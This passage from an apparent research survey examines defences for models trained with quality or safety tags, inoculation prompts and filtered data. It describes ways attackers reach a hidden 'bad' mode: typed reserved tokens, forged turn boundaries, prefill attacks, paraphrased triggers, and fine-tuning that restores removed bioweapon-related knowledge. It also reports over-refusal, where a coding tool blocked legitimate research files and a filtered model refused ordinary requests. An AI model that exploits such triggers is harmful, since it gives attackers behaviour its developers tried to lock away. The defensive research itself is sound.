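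A similar ceiling explains an earlier result. Deng and colleagues reported in 2026 that splitting the markers had no effect on Qwen3-8B, because the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that tiny change on their own cases. But when they let the model write complete answers, splitting the markers in the same way cut attack success by 54 percentage points, so a probability that close to 100% was a poor measure of what the model would do after reasoning.

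### Do the findings apply to quality and safety tags?

A user should be able to enter a training tag in much the same way, because a tokenizer matches strings against its table regardless of what the tokens do. The image placeholders in vLLM are an example. But Yang and colleagues counted only tokens that appear in chat templates, so we can't tell from their 100% figure how many released tokenizers contain a training tag.

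The attack success rates don't show how strongly a typed "bad" tag would affect a model. They measure how often a forged boundary makes a model obey someone else's instruction, whereas a "bad" tag is supposed to change the kind of text the model writes. Conversation markers also get their influence from post-training, where they appear at every turn, and a tag used only in pretraining would not have that reinforcement.

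An older incident suggests that pretraining associations can survive chat training. *Little Bobby* (Carlini, 2023) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 wrote its end-of-document token midway through an answer about programming, then continued with unrelated text about obesity. Carlini guesses that the base model still treated the token as the end of a document and started a new one. When the same token appeared in the user's message, GPT-4 ignored it. A tokenizer fix would not have prevented the change of topic, because the token came from the model's output.

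The tag's position may also matter, since Lee and colleagues' token did not work inside a user's question. A user might get around this by forging a turn boundary, which would let them write what seems to be the start of the answer. If so, a provider would have to protect the conversation markers as well as the tag, though neither study tested a forged boundary together with a tag.

However, **the tokenizer fix might work better for tags** than for conversation markers. A misspelled conversation marker still looks like part of a chat log, and models can use that resemblance. If a tag is an arbitrary string that always became one reserved token in training, the model has had little chance to learn a meaning for the ordinary tokens that spell it. This argument is weaker for a tag spelled with a meaningful word, since O'Brien and colleagues found that the ordinary word "quarantine" had much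 of the effect of their invented token.

Researchers could answer most of these questions by applying Zhan and colleagues' comparison to an assistant trained with reserved quality tags. They would put the same tag into a user's message in both encodings and measure how often the bad behaviour appears.

### Hosted services and self-hosted models

Neither study shows what happens on a closed commercial service. Yang and colleagues examined published tokenizers, and Zhan and colleagues exclude services that reject reserved strings. Users of a hosted service usually can't see which token numbers their text becomes, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the audit there.

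Some providers seem to be more careful. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error by default when text matches a special token, according to a copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork. A comment in the code warns that such tokens can trick a model into unwanted behaviour. Companies can override this default, and the library doesn't prove how any particular product handles messages.

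Rejecting the text can block legitimate work. In *Disallowed special token found*, krzysztop, a user of Sourcegraph's coding tools, reports that the product refused to read files containing special tokens, which krzysztop was using to study language models. The reply on the company's forum was that the refusal was a deliberate guard against prompt injection. Nameless tokenization would let the files through as ordinary text.

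A hosted service is not automatically safer than a self-hosted model. Many companies offer open models using the same serving software as everyone else, and if they keep the default settings, their users can type reserved tokens too. The operator can fix this without retraining by encoding user messages and tool results separately from the template.

The fix protects an application from its users and from outsiders, but not from the person running the model. Anyone with the weights can restore the original tokenizer or give the model the reserved token's number directly. Yang and colleagues say no tokenizer defence can cover these people, or customers of a service that accepts token numbers instead of text.

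## Which defences keep the tagged mode closed?

Besides the tokenizer fix, defences can act on the server, on the finished weights or during training. Server defences need few resources but work only while the provider runs them. Changes to the weights stay with the model wherever it runs. Most of the experimental evidence is about changes made in training.

### Defences on the server

The server can add the favourable tag to every conversation. This uses a few tokens per request, and a provider that trained with tags often has to do it anyway to benefit from them.

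The provider can put its tag after the user's message, directly before the answer, as OpenChat's template does. This is probably safer than putting it before the user's text, as Korbak and colleagues did in their red-team experiment. There seems to be no published test of the server's favourable tag against a user's unfavourable one, so the strength of this defence is unknown. The provider would also have to put the tag in the chat template, because application developers write the system prompt and could undo the defence there.

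The server can also remove tags from incoming text. Nameless tokenization does this for reserved tokens, and plain-text tags need a filter. The filter has to recheck the text after each deletion, because removing one tag can join the characters around it into a new tag. It also has to cover web pages and tool results, or an outsider can still plant a tag. Removal works best for tags that people have no innocent reason to type.

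**Masking**, which Korbak and colleagues used in their experiments, stops the model from writing a tag itself. At each step, the software sets the tag's probability to zero and scales up the rest. If the tag "bad" had a probability of 20%, the software divides every other token's probability by 0.8. This takes almost no extra computation, but it doesn't affect a tag already in the input. The model may also still describe the bad context in other words, as O'Brien and colleagues' models did. A service that uses Safe Beam Search has to read the warning token's probability before masking it.

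### A separator that only the server can write

A proposal from 2026 would build the division between trusted and untrusted text into training. Before every training text, the developer puts a description of what kind of text it is and how far to trust it, followed by a special separator. The ordinary tokenizer can't produce the separator, so only the server can place it. When the model is in use, the server writes its trusted instructions, adds the separator and puts everything from users after it. The server can also add a second separator and more trusted instructions at the end.

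A chat user could still type a tag, but it would arrive on the untrusted side, where the developer can train the model to give it less weight. The proposal includes no experiments, but Zhan and colleagues' results offer it some support, since reserved markers gave most of their models a signal that the same characters in ordinary tokens did not. However, Yang and colleagues found that forged turns often worked even as ordinary text, so making the separator impossible to forge may not be enough to make a model treat the two sides differently. The separator also would not stop a user from describing a situation that resembles the bad training context.

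The proposal's author concedes that a model this easy to steer is itself a risk. Researchers could change the trusted description to make the same weights imitate a misaligned model for useful experiments, but a hack or a mistake could have the same effect on a working agent. The author compares this to having a "helpful-only" model available, one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

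Another concession is that the model might ignore the description if bad examples are common enough in some setting. If most programming tasks in training contained cheating, for example, the model might learn to cheat on programming tasks whatever the description said. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, coding prompts brought out misalignment, which suggests the worry is realistic.

### Deleting the token or its direction

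Korbak and commenters on the 2023 paper suggested changing the model before release, either by deleting the "bad" token or by suppressing the direction in the network that represents it. There seems to be no published test of either idea on a model trained with those tags.

The developer can delete the token by removing its vector from the model and its entry from the tokenizer. This takes almost no work and should not affect how the model handles ordinary text, which never contained the token. Africa and Holmes delete their invented token in this way, so the step is practical.

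However, deletion leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including what it learned about writing the text that followed "bad". In the earlier invented example, a passage that was a hundred times as common in "bad" text raised the rate of toxic output to about 78% without any tag, so deleting the tag would not change that figure. Zhan and colleagues found that replacing a forged marker's vector with that of a different reserved token barely reduced the marker's effect. They studied conversation markers, but if quality tags behave similarly, a developer would have to check the remaining tokens too.

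Suppressing a direction goes deeper into the network. The developer could run the model on the same text after "good" and after "bad" and average the difference between its internal activations. This gives a direction v, scaled to length one. For each activation h, the software then removes the part that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

If the bad mode depends on that direction, this defence should weaken the mode even when a paraphrase triggers it. But the mode may depend on several directions, and the model may also use v for something useful, such as recognising abuse.

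There is some indirect evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues reduced toxicity by adjusting activations while the model wrote, though their training text had no tags. *Inoculation Adapters* includes a related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the directions for an unwanted trait during training. On average, it was worse than inoculation prompting at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. This gives little reason to expect that removing a direction from a finished model would remove the unwanted trait and leave the wanted one intact, though it isn't a direct test.

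Someone with open weights can't use a vector the developer has deleted, but they could train a new one, as Hewitt and colleagues did for their invented words.

### Training the model to ignore the restored prompt

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to two versions of a prompt. In June 2026, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* applied it to models that had already been through inoculation prompting:

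1. The researchers collected 200 of the model's own answers, with no system prompt.
2. They put the inoculation prompt in front of each question and kept the answer unchanged.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs for one epoch, or one pass through the data.

The extra training takes the model's answers to questions asked without the inoculation prompt and makes the model more likely to give the same answers when the prompt is present, so that the prompt no longer changes them. In a stricter version, the researchers first discarded any misaligned answers, which left about 126 question-answer pairs.

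They used three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and compared five kinds of training on harmful advice:

- the harmful data with no system prompt
- the harmful data with an inoculation prompt
- the harmful data with a neutral prompt that named only the topic
- inoculation followed by consistency training
- inoculation followed by 200 ordinary instructions, to check whether any further training would help

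The main dataset contained dangerous advice about extreme sports. The inoculated models gave almost no misaligned answers without the prompt, but 28.9 to 40.4% of their answers were misaligned when it was restored, depending on the model. Consistency training reduced that rate by 96 to 100%, and the rate without the prompt stayed near zero. The ordinary instructions helped only partly. On the financial and medical advice datasets, the average rate with the prompt restored was also at most 2% after consistency training.

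The protection extended to other wordings. The researchers tried 17 other system prompts, including paraphrases and indirect descriptions of a character. For extreme sports, no paraphrase or indirect prompt produced more than 3% misaligned answers. The rate was at most 4% for medical advice and 2% for financial advice, except under a general prompt that described the assistant as malicious. In that case, the model may partly have been following the prompt's instructions, because Dubiński and colleagues found that a malicious prompt also made the original GPT-4.1 misaligned.

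The neutral prompt, which named only the topic, left a gap similar to the inoculation prompt's. The researchers conclude that the description of the trait makes the trigger work, but in that case the neutral prompt should have left a smaller gap. The result seems to fit better with conditionalization, in which any fixed prompt can become a trigger.

Consistency training needs fewer than 200 examples and no new human-written answers. However, the developer has to know the prompt, and can no longer use it to select the bad mode for research. The method also trains the model to answer as it does without the prompt, which can reinforce those answers if they are bad.

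The researchers also tested consistency training on contexts that no developer had planned. Given 32 harmless biographical facts about a villain, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters took on the villain's identity 93% of the time. After consistency training that used only facts about Hitler, the model took on the identity of none of the 44 people and characters tested.

But a model can also learn too broad a lesson. The researchers trained another Gemma model to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. When they put facts about five notorious figures after the question, the model's average alignment score fell from 77.8 out of 100 before training to 48.0 after it. They suggest it had learned to cooperate with whatever the user asked, including role-play.

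Another test, the prefill attack, is relevant to tags that appear directly before an answer. The attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. This raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 in the Gemma model. After consistency training, the attack had no measurable effect on either model. Three other versions of consistency training, which match the model's internal states instead of its answers, did not work by themselves. They compare states at the prompt's positions, which the model processes before it reaches the attacker's words.

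None of these experiments used a quality or safety tag from pretraining. A developer could try the same procedure with the tag "bad" in place of the inoculation prompt, but if the tag marked billions of tokens in pretraining, the model may need far more than 200 examples to unlearn its meaning.

### Keeping the unwanted trait in removable weights

An inoculation prompt can become a trigger because other people can write the same text. *Inoculation Adapters*, also from June 2026, replaces the prompt with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later detach.

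The developer first trains one adapter, B, on examples of only the unwanted trait. They then freeze B, attach it to the model and train a second adapter, T, on data that shows both the wanted and unwanted traits. Finally, they discard B. If W is the original model's weights, the arrangement is

during training: W + B + T, where only T changes

in use: W + T

Because B already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on T to learn it. The benefit depends on B's content, since an adapter of random weights did not help and one carrying an unrelated trait was much less effective.

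The researchers tested nine combinations of traits in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they trained a model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher. They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French. The models with inoculation adapters learned some French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop models from learning the cipher, because the original model could not write in it on request.

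Adapters also did well on the two other traits that were hard to elicit with a prompt. A model trained to refuse hate speech did not produce it under an inoculation prompt, so the prompt failed to suppress the trait. A base model followed prompts too unreliably for inoculation to work.

Of the three variants, the gated ones let the model learn how strongly to apply B to each token, and the "complementary" version also adjusts T. The researchers compared them with preventative steering, which pushes the model's activations towards the unwanted trait only during training.

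| Variant | Suppressing the unwanted trait | Keeping the wanted trait | Unexpected triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Strongest | Worse than prompting or steering | None found |
| Gated | Better than steering | About as good as steering | A few weak ones |
| Complementary gates | About as good as steering | About as good as ordinary training | Several clear ones, but weaker than with prompting |

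*Averages over nine setups in Inoculation Adapters, except for the triggers, which the researchers tested in three.*

A developer therefore has to balance the wanted trait against protection from triggers. Results also vary widely between setups, and the averages have wide confidence intervals, so the size of the advantage over prompting and steering is uncertain.

The researchers used an automated auditor called Petri to look for triggers they had not thought of. Petri held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model. The researchers kept the 50 user messages that drew the most harmful replies from each model and gave the combined set to every model. The messages did not make the plain or gated adapter models significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that there are no hidden triggers.

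This method uses no tag that a user could type, and someone who downloads the weights doesn't receive B. The developer has to keep B private because its purpose is to make a model misbehave. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained this way often still shows more of the unwanted trait when directly asked for it than a model trained only on safe data. They have not tested the method with reinforcement learning.

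### Showing the model where the behaviour should stop

Ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave without the prompt, and Riché and Warncke found that rephrasing the prompt usually brings the unwanted trait back. In August 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a different remedy, stratified inoculation prompting. This method, described earlier, is by Dymkiewicz and colleagues and inoculates only the bad examples.

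The prompts for the clean examples fall into four roughly equal groups: general instructions to be helpful, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite behaviour, and explicit orders to reject the inoculation prompt. The last two groups teach the model that a sentence resembling the trigger should not bring out the trait.

A fuller version of the paper from September 2026 covers six setups. The researchers gave the models six kinds of system prompt that did not request the unwanted trait, and scored how strongly the answers showed it on a scale from 0 to 100.

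| Unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering agreement | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

*Average scores from Dymkiewicz and colleagues. Lower is better.*

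The first version, with five setups, reported that the method did as well on average as training on clean data only. The fuller results are less favourable, as the method scored significantly higher than clean-data training in four of the six setups. In the three setups with harmful advice, the highest scores came from prompts with the same sentence structure as the inoculation prompt. For financial advice, these included a request for "thorough" advice, which an application developer might easily write.

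Emergent misalignment also fell. After training on harmful financial advice, the ordinary inoculated model gave harmful answers to general questions 28.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the stratified model and 3.3% before fine-tuning. These figures exclude answers that failed a coherence check, including more than 60% of the stratified model's answers.

The method needs some clean examples but no extra stage of training. Repeating the clean examples helped even when they made up only 1% of the data. If bad examples are mistakenly included in the clean group, the unwanted trait spreads to ordinary prompts, whereas inoculating a clean example by mistake does little harm. Inoculating is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example. In the financial setup, the method also weakened the wanted trait, the use of technical terms, by 7.8 points compared with ordinary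 inoculation.

The original prompt still works, by design. In the setup with capital letters, it scored 90.6, compared with 14.0 for other requests for capitals. Dymkiewicz and colleagues offer two ways to restrict it.

With **dilution**, the developer also puts the inoculation prompt before some clean examples. The trait's strength under that prompt falls roughly in proportion to the share of bad examples replaced, so replacing half of them about halves it. This is weak protection against a persistent user. If a trigger worked 45% of the time instead of 90%, a user who tried three times would still have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.55³) of succeeding at least once.

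With **password-locking**, the inoculation prompt brings out the trait only when it also contains a rare token, the password. The developer trains on bad examples with the correct password, and on clean examples with a wrong password or none. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried nine wrong passwords and three altered forms of the correct one. Even the most effective of these brought out much less of the trait than the correct password did.

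In the first version of the paper, the researchers also tried an unused reserved token from Llama 3.1 as the password, and it worked about as well as a rare word. They suggest that a provider could remove this token from users' requests, but they did not test this. The defence is also imperfect, because in some setups the correct password brought out part of the trait even without the inoculation prompt.

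### Which of the four people does each defence stop?

| Defence | Chat user | Outsider | Application developer | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server adds the favourable tag | Probably in part | Probably in part | Only if they can't replace it | No |
| Server removes tags | Exact tags | Exact tags, if it also cleans documents | Exact tags, if it also cleans system prompts | No |
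| Server masks tags in the output | Only if they need the model to write the tag | Same | Same | No |
| External separator | Untested | Untested | Not if they can write on the trusted side | No |
| Deleting the token | Exact token | Exact token | Exact token | Until they train a new vector |
| Consistency training | Probably | Probably | Under most prompts tested | Until they fine-tune the model |
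| Plain inoculation adapter | Probably | Probably | Under the indirect prompts tested | Until they fine-tune the model |
| Stratified inoculation | Probably in part | Probably in part | In part | No, the original prompt still works |

Most tests of the three training methods put the trigger in the system prompt, which application developers write. The entries for chat users and outsiders are therefore mostly extrapolations, although the Petri audit did use ordinary user messages. The last column is also partly a judgement, because none of these papers reports trying to restore the unwanted trait by further fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning did restore harmful answers in SafeLM.

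A provider could combine these defences, for example by giving an inoculated model consistency training and removing the original prompt from incoming messages. The filter would handle the exact wording, and the training would handle most paraphrases. No published test seems to measure such a combination.

### How to test a defence

Since a low default rate says little about other prompts, a test should cover at least five conditions:

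1. **The default:** the system prompt that the finished product will use, and no system prompt at all.
2. **The restored tag:** the exact tag or prompt from training, in the position it had there.
3. **Paraphrases:** sentences with the same meaning in different words, and descriptions of a similar situation.
4. **Opposites:** negations of the tag, and requests for the reverse behaviour.
5. **Unrelated prompts:** for example, a system prompt about astronomy, to show how much any unfamiliar prompt changes the answers.

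The paraphrases and opposites should be new to the model. Some defences, such as stratified inoculation, train on negations, so testing with the same ones would show only whether the model had memorised them. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested with new wordings and with some kinds of prompt that they had left out of training entirely.

The tester should repeat the conditions everywhere an attacker can write, including user messages and tool results. They should also run the same prompts on the model from before the tagged training, to rule out ordinary instruction-following as the cause.

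Evaluations should report results for each prompt separately, because an average can hide a trigger. If one paraphrase out of 20 works half the time and the others never work, the average success rate is only 2.5%, but an attacker can keep using the one that works.

The number of samples sets a limit on what a clean result can show. Suppose a model gives no bad answers in n independent samples. If its true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

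(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a tester sees no failures in 100 samples, the true failure rate could still be about 3% (the "rule of three"), since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. If 10,000 people a day then used the trigger, about 300 of them could get a bad answer. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 samples without a failure.

The prefill test in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* used 50 harmful requests, so even with a perfect result, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. Each of the 17 other system prompts had 160 answers per model, so if none were misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9%.

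The rule assumes independent samples, but repeated answers to the same question are not fully independent. *Inoculation Adapters* collected 1,920 answers per condition in its trigger tests, but these came from only 48 questions. If the model misbehaves on a subject that none of the questions covers, more answers to the same questions won't reveal it.

The limit also applies only to the prompts tested. Attackers search for a prompt that works, so testers should too, for example with an automated auditor that adapts to the model's answers. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not run such a search, and they acknowledge that other prompts might bring out the unwanted trait.

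## When is removing the data safer than tagging it?

Most of these defences stop working once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model with their own software and retrain it. A model trained on tagged data has already learned from the labelled text, so the user only has to elicit what it learned. If the developer leaves the text out of training, the user has to find similar text and train the model on it.

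The size of this obstacle depends on what the text teaches. The evidence for removal is strong for specialised knowledge and much weaker for habits such as abusive language.

### Filtering dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. They found these documents by searching for technical terms from a list. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Their weak filter also used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens, and restored some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

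The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They set aside nearly a third of the questions because three other models could all answer them from the answer options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, compared with 34.7% for the model trained with the strong filter and 33.9% for the one trained with the weak filter. Guessing would give 25%. In a harder version, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their scores on general tests.

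The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects, an attack open to anyone with the weights. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

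Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can do that could easily train for longer. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone with a tagged model doesn't need to gather such data, because the developer has already collected the text and trained the model on it.

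Removed data is easier to obtain in some fields than in others. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. But public databases hold many such genomes, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2 on them can improve some of its dual-use abilities, meaning those with both helpful and harmful uses.

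### What if the missing facts are in the prompt?

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defence held when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also warns that prompts can reintroduce knowledge that a developer has removed.

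This weakness is less serious in one respect than a tagged mode that users can reach, because the attack works only if the user or a search tool can find the facts, whereas a tag can bring out facts the user doesn't have. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could look the facts up without the model. However, a capable model might also explain a difficult paper or combine several, which their multiple-choice test did not measure.

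### Filtering individual tokens

If a page contains one unwanted sentence, a document filter must either discard the whole page or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this by filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving related subjects such as biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

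They tried two methods, loss masking and removal. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also leaves out that training, and it replaces the tokens in the text with a placeholder. The placeholder is a reserved token, but typing it into a prompt should reveal little, because the model was never trained to predict the text it replaces.

At the largest size, removal left the model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, and the largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

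The figure of 7,000 does not describe the cost of an attack. Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning it took to make each 1.8-billion-parameter model as good at predicting medical text as the unfiltered one. They compared this with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining:

| Protection | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
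| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

Document filtering was therefore only slightly harder to undo than RMU, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different models, attacks and measures, and predicting medical text is an easier goal than answering expert questions. A developer can't assume that a filter will be as hard to undo in another field.

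Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered data with gradient ascent on the unwanted text, which adjusts the parameters to make that text less probable. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to restore the model's performance as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also reduces general ability somewhat, although this trade-off improved with model size. Conditional training instead teaches the model to produce the unwanted text, which is tagged "bad".

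A model can learn to refuse requests about a subject even when that subject has been removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of other requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

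### Knowledge and tendencies

The results are less encouraging for filtering toxic text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, but it was much more vulnerable to prompts that began with examples of an assistant complying.

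They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. A tendency such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests needs no rare facts, so a few examples may be enough to teach it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers do not yet understand which types of capability filtering works for.

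Some knowledge is hard to separate from useful skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where attack and defence require much of the same expertise. It also raises the question of whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters. If they do, a few documents that the filter misses could matter more in a large model than in the small ones tested so far.

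### The case for keeping toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text made models less likely to generate it but also worse at recognising it. Li, Chen and colleagues, whose work on toxic pretraining data was discussed earlier, argue that developers should keep some toxic text for this reason.

In the experiments, toxic text from 4chan made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. The experiments used steering to suppress toxicity, shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, small components of the network, away from the toxic direction. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text was toxic.

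| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

*Toxicity of responses to ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, from Li, Chen and colleagues.*

Strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the version trained on 4chan posts. Weak steering had little effect on this ability.

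Li, Chen and colleagues also compared steering directly with tagging. They trained models with two kinds of toxicity label from Prabhumoye and colleagues, a numerical score and a plain sentence. With the favourable label in the prompt, these models scored 22.0 and 19.0 on the same test. Weak steering of the model trained on untagged 4chan posts achieved a better score, 16.3, and harmed ordinary text prediction less. Steering's advantage was larger on a second set of prompts. In this small model, developers could therefore keep the toxic text and control its effects without giving users a label to type.

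Much of this advantage disappears when the weights are open. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the steering, and the model trained on 4chan posts is then more toxic than the clean one. They could probably also steer it towards toxicity, and a more distinct direction for toxicity might make that easier, although the study doesn't report trying it.

Preference training can put some of the benefit into the weights. Afterwards, the toxicity score was 27.5 for the model trained on data with 10% toxic text and 38.9 for the clean model. But Li, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a shift in the activations can override preference training too. Their evidence on jailbreaks is weak. An attack using optimised strings succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests against the strongly steered model trained with toxic data, compared with 46% against the strongly steered clean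 model. The difference is 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be removed

As a middle course between tagging unwanted text and discarding it, the developer can train on the text but direct what the model learns from it into a separate set of parameters. The developer can then delete those parameters before release or keep them for approved users.

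Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology articles from Wikipedia and a model of 254 million parameters. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Training treated three kinds of text differently:

1. On text labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters changed.
2. On text labelled as something else, the reserved parameters were set to zero, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
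3. On text without a label, the whole model was active and any parameter could change.

The reserved parameters were permanently set to zero after training. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost ability, compared with 13 million after RMU. When the data was filtered instead, an attacker needed 85 million tokens if only the biology articles were removed, and 92 million if medicine, chemistry and environmental science were removed as well. The reserved-parameter method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6%.

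Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added small modules beside the main feed-forward block in each layer, one for each restricted subject. For an input h, the combined output is

E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₖEₖ(h)

E₀ is the shared block, the other E terms are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. In a model with 800 million parameters, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code.

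With a module switched off, the model was about as weak in that module's subject as a model trained on filtered data. Filtering would have required five training runs to produce the five versions compared, whereas this method needed one. Several modules also worked well together, so four modules allow 16 versions of the model. The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one run each.

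Missing labels harm both methods less than they harm filtering. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialise, similar text without a label tends to change them too. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish. The finished model retained only as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from about 965,000 tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

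The separation is imperfect. In the experiment with four subjects, Roland and colleagues let the restricted text change the shared parameters half the time, because this improved the model's performance. Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether chat training would weaken the separation. Shilov and colleagues expect that their model, like a filtered one, can still use facts supplied in the prompt.

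### How a removable module differs from a tag

These methods also need someone to label the text, but the label only determines which parameters are active and which ones training can change. Unlike a tag, it is never part of the model's input. With tagging, both modes share the same parameters.

On a hosted service, the provider's software sets each m in the formula, and nothing a user types can change it. With open weights, the protection depends on deleting the module. If a developer published all the parameters and only set m to 0 in the software, anyone with a copy could set it back to 1. Roland and colleagues found that gradually restoring a module's contribution brings the ability back to the level of ordinary training.

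Inoculation adapters separate unwanted traits in a similar way during fine-tuning. The two pretraining studies tested separation on subjects and a language, so it is unclear whether a tendency such as deceit, which can appear in text on any subject, would stay inside a module.

### Should anyone release a model with a "criminality" tag?

People debated this question online soon after Korbak and colleagues published their work on conditional training. One participant had proposed extending the method to tags for deceit, criminality, power-seeking and other behaviour.

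Others objected that tagging would create a simple switch for bad behaviour, so that a software bug or a leak of the weights could produce a badly misaligned system. The proposal's author agreed that it would be unwise to publish the weights of a model with a criminality tag, since criminals could use the tag to turn on the bad behaviour. But the author thought the switch could still be useful inside a secure laboratory, where researchers need to reproduce bad behaviour reliably to test their safety measures.

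One proposal for making a public version is to train a second model to behave like the first with the criminality tag permanently off, and release only the second. Rathi and Radford cite work that gives this some support, in which a new model trained to imitate one that had undergone unlearning performed as well as a model trained only on harmless data. That work did not involve tags, so it doesn't show how much of a tagged mode would carry over. The developer would have to train the second model on outputs that contain no criminal behaviour, and pay for the extra training.

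The public version would probably also write crime fiction badly. This was the hardest part of the debate, because novelists and criminologists have good reasons to want a model that understands criminals. The author thought developers should lock some behaviours permanently and leave others adjustable, but acknowledged that deciding which behaviours to lock would be hard.

A "criminality" tag would also mix two kinds of data. Instructions for making a weapon give the model knowledge, and removing them could make a lasting difference. Text in which a character lies or threatens people teaches the model a tendency, which someone with the weights could probably teach it again with little effort if the text were removed.

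### Choosing by type of data and form of release

For **poor writing**, tagging is usually better than removing the data, because Cui and colleagues found gains from tagging and an attacker could do little with worse answers. Filtering for quality can also make models generate more toxic text, as *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found. The main exception is low-quality code, which may contain security flaws.

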